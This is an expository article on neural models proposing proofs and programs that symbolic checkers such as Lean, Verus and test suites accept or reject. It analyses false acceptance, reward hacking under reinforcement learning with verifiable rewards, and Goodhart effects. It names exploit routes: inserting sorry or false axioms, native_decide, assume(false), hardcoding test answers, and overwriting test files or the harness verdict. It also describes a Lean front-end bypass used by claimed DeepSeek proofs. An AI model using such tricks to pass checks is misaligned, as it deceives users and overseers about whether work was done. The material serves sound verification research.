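# Capable neural proposers and the loopholes of symbolic checkers

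## What proposers and checkers are, and where a checker can fail

In generate-and-check, one system, the proposer, produces candidate answers, and a separate procedure, the checker, accepts or rejects each one. In the neuro-symbolic form, the proposer is a neural network, today usually a large language model, and the checker is symbolic, meaning that it is a program that applies fixed rules. Proposers write mathematical proofs, computer programs and logical rules. Checkers include proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which check proofs step by step; program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, which try to prove that code meets a written contract; test suites, which run code on chosen inputs; and logic engines, which test whether a set of conclusions obeys given rules.

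A checker judges a candidate against a specification, which may be a formal statement, a contract or a set of tests. The specification can differ from the intended task, which is what its writers wanted done. A false acceptance occurs when the checker accepts an output that fails the intended task, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects an output that fulfils it. A more capable proposer may find more ways to pass the checker without doing the task, but it is also better able to do the task, so it is unclear whether a fixed checker protects less as proposers improve.

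### Why the arrangement looked safe

Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example from propositional logic with four clauses: (1) x or y; (2) x or not y; (3) not x or y; (4) not x or not y. No assignment of true and false to x and y satisfies all four, and a solver that finds this can provide a two-step certificate. First, if x is false, clause 1 forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. Second, if x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. Each step lists the clauses to look at and their order, so the checker follows the list without searching. With 300 variables there are about 10^90 possible assignments, and the solver may need a long and clever search, but the checker still only follows a list, which may also be long.

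A checker can also be much smaller than a proposer. In *Lean*, lecture notes for an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the proof assistant as a small trusted checker facing untrusted search. Lean's final check happens in its kernel, a core program that they put at roughly 8,000 lines of C++, which a specialist can read. Lean's creator, de Moura, lists a neural prover with 671 billion parameters in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. Nobody can predict what that model will write by reading its parameters.

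Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a safety programme on these two facts. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs whatever the system's aims. They propose that powerful hardware run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, gives an everyday version of the argument, which is that an AI may well produce a wrong proof, but the proof assistant will then reject it.

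That argument is correct for a sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a proof of something that does not follow from its axioms. But it covers only the step from axioms to formal statement, and Tegmark and Omohundro treat writing the specification as a separate job, which they want to leave to humans. Also, not all checkers are small. Verus, as Philipp explains, relies on a solver called z3 instead of checking proofs itself. It translates a program and its contract into logical queries and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every one. The trusted base, which is all the software and assumptions that must be right for an acceptance to be valid, then includes the translation and the solver, and z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs.

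### Reward and Goodhart's law

Besides filtering finished work, checkers now provide the training signal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several candidates for a problem, and the checker runs on each. A program around the checker, called the harness, turns each verdict into a number, in the simplest case 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make outputs like the accepted ones more probable, and the cycle repeats over many thousands of problems. The reward doesn't depend on how a candidate passed, so a trick that the checker wrongly accepts as a proof earns the same reward as a real proof. Getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose is called reward hacking.

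The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Here the measure is acceptance by the checker and the goal is the intended task. Acceptance is hardly a target for a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true, since a faked acceptance would be useless to her, but under RLVR it is the only target. De Moura warns in his slides that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". Selection has a similar effect without training, because someone who samples a model a thousand times and keeps whatever passes is also searching for acceptance.

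### How Lean checks a short proof

Freer and Subramanian use a one-bit encryption scheme as an example. In Lean, with the two variables renamed, it looks like this:

```
def bxor : Bool → Bool → Bool
  | true,  true  => false
  | false, false => false
  | _,     _     => true

def enc (msg key : Bool) : Bool := bxor msg key

theorem otp_roundtrip (msg key : Bool) : enc (enc msg key) key = msg := by
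  cases msg <;> cases key <;> rfl
```

The function `enc` combines a message bit `msg` with a key bit `key` and returns true exactly when they differ. The theorem is that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the message. Everything between the theorem's name and the last `:=` is the statement, and the final line is the proof.

The *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the official Lean Language Reference describes how Lean processes such a file. A parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the one people write in. As part of this translation, it runs the tactics, which are small programs that construct proofs. Here `cases msg` splits the problem into `msg` true and `msg` false, `cases key` splits each half again, and `rfl` closes the four resulting goals by computing both sides.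 For instance, when `msg` and `key` are both true, the inner encryption gives false, and encrypting false with the same key gives true, the original message. The elaborator outputs a proof term, a single object that spells out every step.

The proof term goes to the kernel. In Lean's logic, a proposition is a type and a proof is a term of that type, so the kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the theorem's statement. A bug in the `cases` tactic could produce a malformed term, but the kernel would reject it. Bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness, as the Lean Language Reference notes. The online book *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this design the de Bruijn criterion, meaning that to believe a proof, one needs to trust only the small program that checked it, not the search that found it.

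Finally, the command `#print axioms otp_roundtrip` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For this proof, Freer and Subramanian get only `propext`, the axiom that logically equivalent propositions are equal. It is one of three standard axioms, along with `Quot.sound`, which concerns quotients, and `Classical.choice`, which concerns choosing an element from a nonempty type. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses all three freely.

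### Placeholders, added axioms and native_decide

Lean also has escape hatches, legitimate features that let a user skip a proof obligation. The most common is `sorry`, a placeholder that lets mathematicians sketch a long argument and fill in the proofs later. It invokes an axiom named `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows, and Lean issues a warning but no error. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows a check mark beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains `sorry`. The axiom report does follow dependencies, so it lists `sorryAx` in such cases.

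A user can also declare a new axiom, and Lean has no way to check that it is consistent with the rest. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows how little it takes:

```
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The kernel accepts the second line, and rightly, because 2 = 5 does follow from a falsehood. The axiom report names `false_is_true`.

Lean's `native_decide` tactic is faster than `decide` but requires trusting more code. `decide` proves statements that can be settled by calculation, such as the claim that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500, by running the calculation inside the kernel. `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code and runs that instead, which Freer and Subramanian say can be 10,000 times faster, and Lean then takes the answer as an axiom. The proof therefore depends on the whole compiler as well as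 the kernel, and on every faster implementation that a library has substituted for a definition and that is supposed to be equivalent. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, note that known bugs in the compiler and in such replacements have produced proofs of `False`. Older versions of Lean marked proofs that use `native_decide` with general axioms such as `Lean.trustCompiler`. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced that from Lean 4.29.0 each native computation gets its own axiom, whose name identifies the tactic that added it. A filter that rejects only the old names will therefore miss the new ones, but a filter that allows only the three standard axioms catches both.

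A clean axiom report is weaker evidence when the file's author is untrusted, because Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while it runs, including compromising the machine doing the checking. The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class, and recommends a tool called comparator for checking them. A person first writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof term, and replays it outside the sandbox through Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both. It also confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one. According to the manual, users must still trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator's own code, and the theorem statement, and must assume that the checkers used don't all share a bug.

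### Four places where false acceptance arises

*The specification is weaker than intended.* Suppose the task is to write an encryption function, and the specification is the round-trip theorem above. A proposer could define `enc msg key` as `msg`. Encrypting twice then gives back `msg`, so the theorem holds. The axiom report is clean and every part of Lean has worked correctly, but the function hides nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a similar gap in a benchmark problem that required a proof of an inequality and the cases in which equality holds. The formal statement included only the inequality.

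*The check covers only some cases.* Suppose the specification is now three messages with their correct encryptions. A program that stores the three answers and returns nonsense for everything else will pass. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, a point The Peterman Post put to de Moura in an interview. Formal tools can have the same limit. Philipp mentions security analyses that rule out a leak only up to a fixed bound on the program's execution, so a leak may still exist beyond it.

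*The checker has a bug or an open escape hatch.* In Verus, a programmer may write `assume(false)`, which tells the verifier to treat a false statement as true from that point on. Every later proof obligation then follows, so the encryption function verifies no matter what it does. This escape hatch is documented and can be forbidden, but a bug has to be found before anyone can fix it. A solver may report "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution, a kernel may accept an ill-formed definition, or a defect in Lean's front end may let a proof through without the ordinary kernel check, as happened with at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

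*The harness misreads the verdict, or the proposer can alter it.* Philipp planted defects in his own verified proof checker to see what would catch them. In one version, he swapped the calls that end the program after acceptance and rejection. The altered checker still passed formal verification, but it printed "verified" on every certificate it rejected. He then extended the proof to cover the printing of the verdict. Submitted code that runs on the same machine as the harness, with the same permissions, can also overwrite the test files or write the expected success message itself.

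The location of a failure matters because a repair in one place does not fix failures elsewhere. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that reviewing a dataset does not fix a kernel bypass, and that restricting tactics does not restore a missing hypothesis. A proof that the kernel is sound would close part of the third gap and none of the other three.

### How protective a checker is

A user who receives an accepted output wants to know how likely it is to be what was wanted. So the protectiveness of a checker is the share of accepted outputs that fulfil the intended task. If a proposer's accepted outputs include *a* that fulfil the task and *f* that do not, then

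P = a / (a + f).

Soundness is a property of the checker alone, but protectiveness also depends on the specification and the proposer, so it can change while the checker stays the same. In an invented example, a weak proposer produces 1,000 outputs, and the checker accepts 100 good ones and 1 bad one, so P, the share of accepted outputs that are good, is 99.0 percent. A stronger proposer also produces 1,000 outputs, but the checker accepts 600 good ones and 50 bad ones, and P falls to 92.3 percent. If the checker had accepted only 1 bad output from the stronger proposer, P would have risen to 99.8 percent, so greater capability alone does not determine whether P rises or falls.

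The bad acceptances in *f* are either ordinary mistakes that the checker misses, such as a program error that no test triggers, or exploits, which pass because of a loophole. A better proposer makes fewer mistakes but may find more exploits. A checker with wide gaps in coverage can therefore look more protective as models improve, simply because the models make fewer mistakes.

False rejections lower P because they reduce the number of good outputs accepted. If a harness wrongly rejects half of the stronger proposer's 600 good outputs and still accepts the 50 bad ones, P drops to 85.7 percent. In training, false rejections also deny honest work its reward. On a task with no honest solution, such as a benchmark theorem that is false as stated, *a* is zero, so every acceptance is false.

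### Ability and tendency

The number of exploits among a model's outputs reflects both its ability to exploit the checker and its tendency to do so. Ability is how often the model can find and carry out an exploit when asked to, and tendency is how often it submits one when given the ordinary task and instructions. A very able model can still submit exploits rarely, perhaps because it can solve the task without them, while a much weaker model can submit them often because it happened to find a pattern that the checker accepts.

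RLVR can sharply raise a model's tendency to use loopholes with little change in its ability. If one sample in ten thousand uses a loophole and the harness rewards it, training makes that pattern more probable even without any plan to deceive, especially on problems where honest attempts get no reward. Freer and Subramanian remark that a language model will find workarounds that compile, such as inserting `sorry` or exploiting native evaluation, even if it isn't trying to mislead anyone. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) raised the possibility that the model behind the DeepSeek exploit had treated the faulty step as legitimate. Nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning traces.

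Measuring a model's ability to break a checker and measuring its tendency to do so require different experiments. Telling a model to break a checker measures ability, but a high score does not establish that the model would do so unasked. Auditing its ordinary submissions measures tendency under one set of incentives, and a clean audit does not show what the model would do after further training against the same checker.

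## What theory predicts when the proposer gets stronger and the checker stays fixed

Take a single task and a proposer that submits one output. Let *c* be the probability that the output is right and the checker accepts it, and let *e* be the probability that the output is wrong and the checker accepts it anyway. The wrong share of accepted outputs is then

e / (c + e),

which is 1 − P, where P is the protectiveness of the checker. Dividing top and bottom by *c* shows that the share depends only on the ratio e/c. The wrong share therefore rises only if *e* grows by a larger factor than *c*.

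Suppose a model does the task correctly in a fraction *c* = 0.20 of attempts and gets a wrong output past the checker in a fraction *e* = 0.001, so about 0.5 percent of its accepted outputs are wrong. A successor with *c* = 0.60 and *e* = 0.03 does the task three times as often, but it gets wrong outputs past the checker thirty times as often, and the wrong share rises to 4.8 percent. If *e* had stayed at 0.001, the share would have fallen to 0.17 percent.

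Studies of checkers often report a different number, the false-positive rate, which is the share of a model's *wrong* outputs that the checker accepts. This rate can rise while the wrong share of accepted outputs falls, because a stronger model produces fewer wrong outputs. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the original tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks, accept 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. If, for illustration, the weak model writes a correct program 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent, then *e*, the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, is 0.015 × 0.9 = 0.0135 for the weak model and 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.031 for the strong one. The wrong share of accepted programs falls from 11.9 to 3.3 percent even though the false-positive rate rises twentyfold.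 Readers of a claim that stronger models fool fixed tests more often therefore need to know which of these two numbers it refers to.

### Hard exploits and easy exploits

Whether *e* outpaces *c* depends partly on how hard the exploit is compared with the task. In an invented example, an honest solution takes five correct steps in a row and an exploit takes fifteen. The model gets each step right with probability *s* and tries the exploit in 1 percent of its attempts. Then c = 0.99 × s^5 and e = 0.01 × s^15. The last column of the table swaps the step counts, so the exploit takes fewer steps.

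| Chance of getting a step right | Wrong share, exploit harder than the task | Wrong share, exploit easier than the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 0.90 | 0.35% | 2.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.91% | 1.1% |

An exploit that is harder than the task does more harm as the model improves, while an easier one does most of its harm when the model is weak. Finding an unknown soundness bug in a proof kernel is usually hard, while storing the expected answers to three visible tests is easy. Both columns approach 1 percent, the fraction of attempts in which the model tries the exploit, because a model with perfect skill succeeds at whatever it tries. Once skill is near perfect, the wrong share can change much only if the model tries the exploit more or less often.

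Long exploits can also appear suddenly. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the success rate of a fifteen-step exploit rises from about 0.00003 to 0.21. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported that as reinforcement learning agents became more capable, they crossed thresholds where their behavior changed and their true performance dropped sharply. Those agents were far weaker than current language models, and their rewards were numerical scores rather than pass-or-fail verdicts. The results are evidence that thresholds exist, but they don't indicate where one would lie for a prover checked by Lean.

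### Search with an unchanged model

A user can also put more pressure on a checker without changing the model, by sampling many outputs and keeping the first one that passes. Within a single task, this does not alter the wrong share. The probability of ending up with a right output after at most *N* tries is c + (1 − c − e)c + (1 − c − e)²c and so on, which adds up to

[c / (c + e)] × [1 − (1 − c − e)^N].

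Iyengar derives the same formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted outputs. The left factor is P, which does not contain *N*, and the right factor is the probability that at least one output passes. More tries therefore make the system more likely to return an answer, but they don't make that answer more trustworthy.

The result is different for a mixture of tasks. In this example, c = 0.5 on 80 tasks, c = 0 on 20 tasks that the model cannot do, and e = 0.001 on all 100. The table gives the expected outcome when the system returns the first accepted output.

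| Tries allowed per task | Right outputs returned | Wrong outputs returned | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 0.1 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 79.8 | 0.4 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 79.8 | 2.1 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 79.8 | 12.8 | 14% |
| No limit | 79.8 | 20.2 | 20% |

The 80 feasible tasks each have an accepted output after a few tries. Nearly all later tries go to the other 20, where only a wrong output can pass. At 1,000 tries, about one in seven acceptances is wrong, even though the checker looked almost perfect on single attempts and neither it nor the model has changed.

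Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, model this effect with easy and hard tasks, using parameters from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on HumanEval. In their model, 58 percent of tasks are easy and 42 percent are hard. The chance of writing a correct program is 87 percent on an easy task and 13 percent on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so a program that passes on the first try is wrong about 16 percent of the time. But each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. The probability of a hard task rises to 83 percent after one rejection and 97 percent after two. As a result, a program that passes on the second try is wrong 42 percent of the time, and one that passes on the third try is wrong 58 percent of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one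 does good, the best policy is to give up after two tries, even when computation is free.

Stroebl and colleagues also show that if a strong model's accuracy on a single try is higher than the accuracy of a weak model's accepted outputs, the weak model cannot match it with any number of tries. The models they compared are now old, but this result does not depend on them.

How soon the erosion begins depends on the false-positive rate. Iyengar proves that an imperfect checker lowers the success probability, relative to a checker that accepts no wrong outputs, by at most *N* times the average false-positive rate, where *N* is the number of tries. If a checker accepts one wrong output in a million, the loss over 1,000 tries is at most 0.1 percentage points. Over a million tries, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

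These results assume that attempts at the same task are independent. The assumption holds for plain resampling but not for an agent that reads a proof assistant's error messages and revises its file, since its chance of success, honest or not, can change with every attempt. Iyengar also shows that a majority vote over repeated checks changes nothing if each output either always passes or always fails. This result fits symbolic checkers very well because a deterministic checker behaves that way. If Lean's kernel accepts a bad proof, running it nine times produces the same acceptance each time.

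### What training does to the ratio

In RLVR the model itself changes. A common form of the training objective rewards acceptance and charges for moving away from the base model, the model before this training. If *q* is the trained model's distribution over outputs for one task, *b* is the base model's, and r(y) is 1 when the checker accepts output *y* and 0 otherwise, the objective is

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q ‖ b).

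The first term is the acceptance rate. The KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/b(y)) over the trained model's outputs, a measure of how far *q* has moved from *b*, and β sets the price of moving. The distribution that maximises J is known exactly:

q*(y) = b(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective as J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is largest at q = q*.

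Now look at what happens to accepted outputs. They all have r(y) = 1, so the optimum multiplies the base probability of each by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, whether the output is right or wrong. The trained model's *e* and *c* both carry that factor, and it cancels in the ratio:

e_trained / c_trained = e / c.

If the base model has c = 0.20 and e = 0.001, then with β = 0.2 the optimum has c = 0.969 and e = 0.0048. Correct outputs and wrong outputs that pass both become almost five times as frequent, so the wrong share of accepted outputs stays at 0.5 percent. Moving probability from one accepted output to another earns no reward, so nothing offsets the penalty for departing from the base model's proportions.

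In this idealised setting, training on one task cannot turn a rare exploit into the usual way of passing, so any such shift must have another cause.

The same formula can be applied to the 80 feasible tasks and the 20 infeasible ones, which have no honest solution, with one try each. The base model's wrong share is 0.25 percent. Training at β = 0.2 leaves the ratio on each feasible task unchanged but raises *e* on the infeasible tasks from 0.001 to 0.13, which brings the overall wrong share to 3.3 percent. At β = 0.1, *e* on the infeasible tasks is 0.96 and the overall wrong share is 19 percent. This is close to the result of unlimited search, except that the trained model produces the exploit on its first try.

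The derivation lets each task's distribution change independently, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every task. Code that overwrites the test file works on every task in the same harness, while a proof of one theorem seldom proves another. An exploit learned on infeasible tasks can therefore spread to tasks the model could have solved.

*Exploration.* The formula also assumes that training accounts for every possible output, but a real run rewards only outputs the model samples. An exploit with a base probability of one in a billion has about a 1 percent chance of turning up in ten million samples. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, calls a repeatable false acceptance exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A stronger proposer may meet this condition where a weaker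 one did not, for example by reading the harness code and working out what the harness checks.

A length penalty favors exploits that are shorter than honest proofs. Suppose the reward also subtracts 0.20 for the length of an honest proof and 0.05 for that of a short exploit. With β = 0.1, this penalty multiplies e/c at the optimum by exp(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5. A time limit can have a similar effect if it cuts off long honest proofs but not short exploits.

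### Training without the ideal optimum

A real training run may not reach q*. Dymetman points out that without the KL term, every distribution over accepted outputs earns the same maximal reward, so a model that always submits one exploit scores as well as one that solves the task in many ways. Some recent training methods drop the term. Even with it, a network that cannot represent q* exactly may concentrate on a handful of accepted outputs as β shrinks, and the reward does not ensure that those outputs are correct. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to maximizing expected reward itself, an effect the KL term only counteracts.

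A small case shows which kind of output wins. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a model with one right output, one exploit and one rejected output, and with a separate adjustable score for each. They train it by plain gradient ascent on the acceptance rate, without a KL term. The logarithm of e/c then changes at the rate

(1 − c − e)(e − c),

so whichever way of passing is already more common gains on the other. With c = 0.20 and e = 0.001, the exploit loses ground. On a harder task with c = 0.0001 and the same *e*, it takes over. Greater honest ability thus protects the training run on tasks where honest solutions lead from the start. Moya and colleagues caution that the result comes from this particular way of setting up the model and need not hold for every network.

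For models in general, they derive a condition under which the wrong share, *w*, grows at a given moment. Let *G*, *H* and *N* be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of right outputs, exploits and rejected outputs. The wrong share grows if and only if

(H − G)·(G − N) + w |H − G|² > 0.

The term on the right is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with *w*, so exploits can lead to more exploits. The term on the left can have either sign. It is positive when a change that favours right outputs over rejected ones also favours exploits over right outputs. This could happen, for example, if learning to write valid Lean syntax helped a model with exploits even more than with correct proofs. If the left-hand term is negative enough to outweigh the right-hand one, the wrong share shrinks. Capability does not appear in the condition, so a stronger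 proposer changes the outcome only through these directions and the current share.

The wrong share can also grow while the model's work improves. When *c* goes from 0.20 to 0.60 and *e* from 0.001 to 0.03, the checker protects less, but the model does the intended task more often. Moya and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only for the stricter case in which acceptance rises while *c* falls. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model may care about *c*, whereas someone who has just received an accepted proof cares about the wrong share.

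A KL penalty limits how far exploits can spread. If the average divergence from the base model is *K*, then *e*, averaged over tasks, can differ from its base value by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02 and a base value of 0.001, *e* cannot exceed 0.101, which is about a hundred times the base value. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the model changes very little, in which case it also learns little.

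The checker's verdicts also cannot reveal whether accepted outputs are correct or exploit a loophole. To prove this, Moya and colleagues consider a full log of a training run, with every output, verdict and update, in two possible worlds. In one, certain accepted outputs are right and the others wrong, and in the other, those labels are reversed. Training uses only the verdicts, so the log is identical in both worlds, and no monitor that has only the log can be reliable in both. A rising pass rate is therefore equally consistent with better proofs and better exploits. The result does not apply to a monitor with independent knowledge of the task, such as a mathematician who reads the accepted proofs. Moya and colleagues also construct a correction that uses the results of such audits to reduce exploits. Its guarantee requires audits that cover all the exploits the model produces, or that at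 least point the correction in the right direction.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

Another line of theory reaches more comfortable conclusions by treating checker errors as noise. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong output with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻, whatever the output looks like. On average, a right output then earns 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one ρ⁺, and the difference is

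J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

(J here is a property of the checker, not the training objective above.) Common RLVR methods compare each output's reward with the average of its group, and Gupta and Joshi explain that the noise therefore scales the learning signal by J. A checker that accepts 30 percent of wrong outputs at random and rejects 10 percent of right ones has J = 0.6. While J is positive, training still moves towards right outputs, only more slowly. At J = 0 the verdict carries no information, and below zero training moves towards wrong outputs. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that a KL penalty replaces this sharp transition with a single stable mixture of right and wrong outputs.

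The crucial assumption is that errors depend only on whether the output is right. A proof assistant or a fixed test suite violates it, because the same file generally gets the same verdict every time. A flawed checker might accept one wrong output in a million on average but always accept a particular trick. The noise calculation then gives a J of almost 1, which suggests no problem. But once a model finds the trick, training can steer it towards using the trick again, which it could not do with random errors. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, too, whether a model could exploit an error mattered more for training than how often the error occurred. A low error rate measured on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence of how a checker will perform under training pressure.

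### Goodhart's law by mechanism

The results so far concern particular ways of selecting outputs, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes more generally how selecting on a measure M can break its connection with a goal G. In its example, a regulator cannot observe G and so permits only states in which M reaches some threshold, which is also how a pass/fail checker selects outputs.

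In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. The counterpart in accepted programs is an ordinary bug that no test happened to trigger. Every inexact measure has this problem. It can arise without any attempt to exploit the checker, and a proposer that makes fewer mistakes reduces it.

In the extremal variant, M tracks G where people have observed both, but not beyond. Tests that catch the bugs human programmers make may be of little use on programs no human would write. A stronger proposer or a longer search can reach such programs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this variant involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up, which makes it harder to anticipate than the regressional one. A checker's good record with weaker models is then poor evidence of how well it will work with stronger ones.

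Causal Goodhart covers interventions that break the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which alters the measure without teaching the students anything. Submitted code that rewrites the harness's verdict is the same kind of intervention. It requires access to the harness as well as skill, so running submissions in a sandbox can block it however capable the proposer is.

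In the adversarial variant, another agent pursues its own ends through the regulator's measure. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant model it by adding the regulator's measure to what the agent already wants. RLVR adds the measure deliberately by making the checker's verdict the reward.

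Work on graded measures gives sharper predictions, but they only partly apply to symbolic checkers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure M as the goal G plus an error, and finds that the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, then among the top values of M, a higher M goes with a *lower* G. This doesn't carry over to a single proof checker, because its verdict is either 0 or 1 and a proposer that already passes cannot score higher. The result is relevant when a harness combines many checks into a score, such as a weighted total over hundreds of tests.

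*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the best-known experimental work on this kind of decline. They optimised language models against a learned reward model, a neural network that stands in for a better judge, and found that enough optimisation lowers the better judge's score. A reward model's errors vary smoothly from one output to the next, whereas a proof assistant may be right on nearly every file and completely wrong on a few, so there is no reason to expect the same curves. Gao and his co-authors wrote that the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward deliberately, and they expected that their scaling laws might stop holding once models could.

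### When no exploit exists

Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy (a way of choosing outputs) to another raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. If all randomised policies are allowed and neither reward values every policy equally, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

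With a pass/fail checker, a single exploit is enough for the proxy, acceptance rate, to rise while the goal, success rate, falls. Suppose one policy solves the task half the time and otherwise submits something the checker rejects, so its acceptance and success rates are both 0.5. Another policy always submits the exploit, so its acceptance rate is 1 and its success rate is 0. The theorem concerns only which policies exist, and it leaves open whether training or search would ever reach the second one.

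The definition is also stricter than a user of accepted outputs needs. Suppose a checker accepts no wrong outputs but rejects some right ones. A policy that always submits one of the rejected right outputs has an acceptance rate of 0 and a success rate of 1. Switching to a policy that passes half the time and is right half the time raises the acceptance rate (the proxy) to 0.5 and lowers the success rate (the goal) to 0.5. The proxy is therefore hackable, even though P is 100 percent because every accepted output is right.

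P depends on whether any wrong output can pass. Suppose the checker is sound, the harness reports its verdict faithfully, and the specification is complete, meaning that every output satisfying it fulfils the intended task. If the harness reports an acceptance, then the checker accepted the output. The output therefore satisfies the specification, because the checker is sound, and fulfils the intended task, because the specification is complete. Hence e = 0 for every proposer.

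No amount of skill, sampling or training changes this. The search formula gives a wrong share of zero for any number of tries, and the KL optimum multiplies zero by exp(1/β)/Z, which is still zero. On an infeasible task nothing passes, so training has nothing to reinforce. In Moya and colleagues' setup, the sets of right outputs and exploits are fixed before training begins and the model only moves probability among them, so an empty set of exploits stays empty. The argument also holds if the checker makes false rejections, since they reduce *c* and leave *e* at zero.

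An *e* of exactly zero is therefore fundamentally different from a very small *e*. A checker with one exploit in a billion outputs can be safer in practice than most software, but enough search on infeasible tasks will eventually find that exploit, and a more capable proposer may find it much sooner.

Stroebl and colleagues place proof checkers in the zero category, as "oracle" verifiers with no false positives. If the kernel is sound, this is true for the formal statement but not always for the intended task. For the round-trip theorem, *e* is positive from the start, because a function that hides nothing also satisfies it. The conditions are easiest to meet for a theorem with a two-line statement that uses only standard definitions, since a mathematician can compare those lines with what she meant. For a large program, somebody must first write down everything it should and must not do.

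## Neural networks that satisfy logical rules with the wrong concepts

The logic engine in a neuro-symbolic predictor can be sound and still accept wrong outputs, because its rules do not fully specify what counts as correct. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of such a system. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns a raw input such as a dashcam image into concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light". Fixed logical rules then turn the concepts into a label such as "stop" or "go". The network is the proposer, and the checker applies the rules to the proposed concepts and compares the resulting label with the correct one.

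The training data usually contains inputs and correct labels but no concepts, because marking every concept in every image is expensive. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, deals with the missing concepts by adding up their probabilities:

p(label | image) = sum of p(concepts | image) over all concept combinations that imply the label.

Suppose the rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. For one image, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. The car may go only if neither is present, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the system predicts "stop" with probability 0.92. If "stop" is correct, training pushes the probability of "stop" towards 1. Raising the probability of either concept does this, whichever one is really in the image.

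### Stopping correctly for the wrong reason

A network could turn on its red-light output for both red lights and pedestrians, and never turn on its pedestrian output. On an empty road, neither output turns on and the car goes. If there is a red light, a pedestrian or both, the red-light output turns on and the car stops. Every stop-or-go label is correct, even if the training data includes every combination of red lights and pedestrians.

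Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut, which they define as a way of assigning concepts that achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but does not match the true concepts. Longer training cannot remove a shortcut, because it already scores as high as the intended solution. The labels cannot distinguish the two, just as a log of verdicts cannot distinguish correct proofs from exploits.

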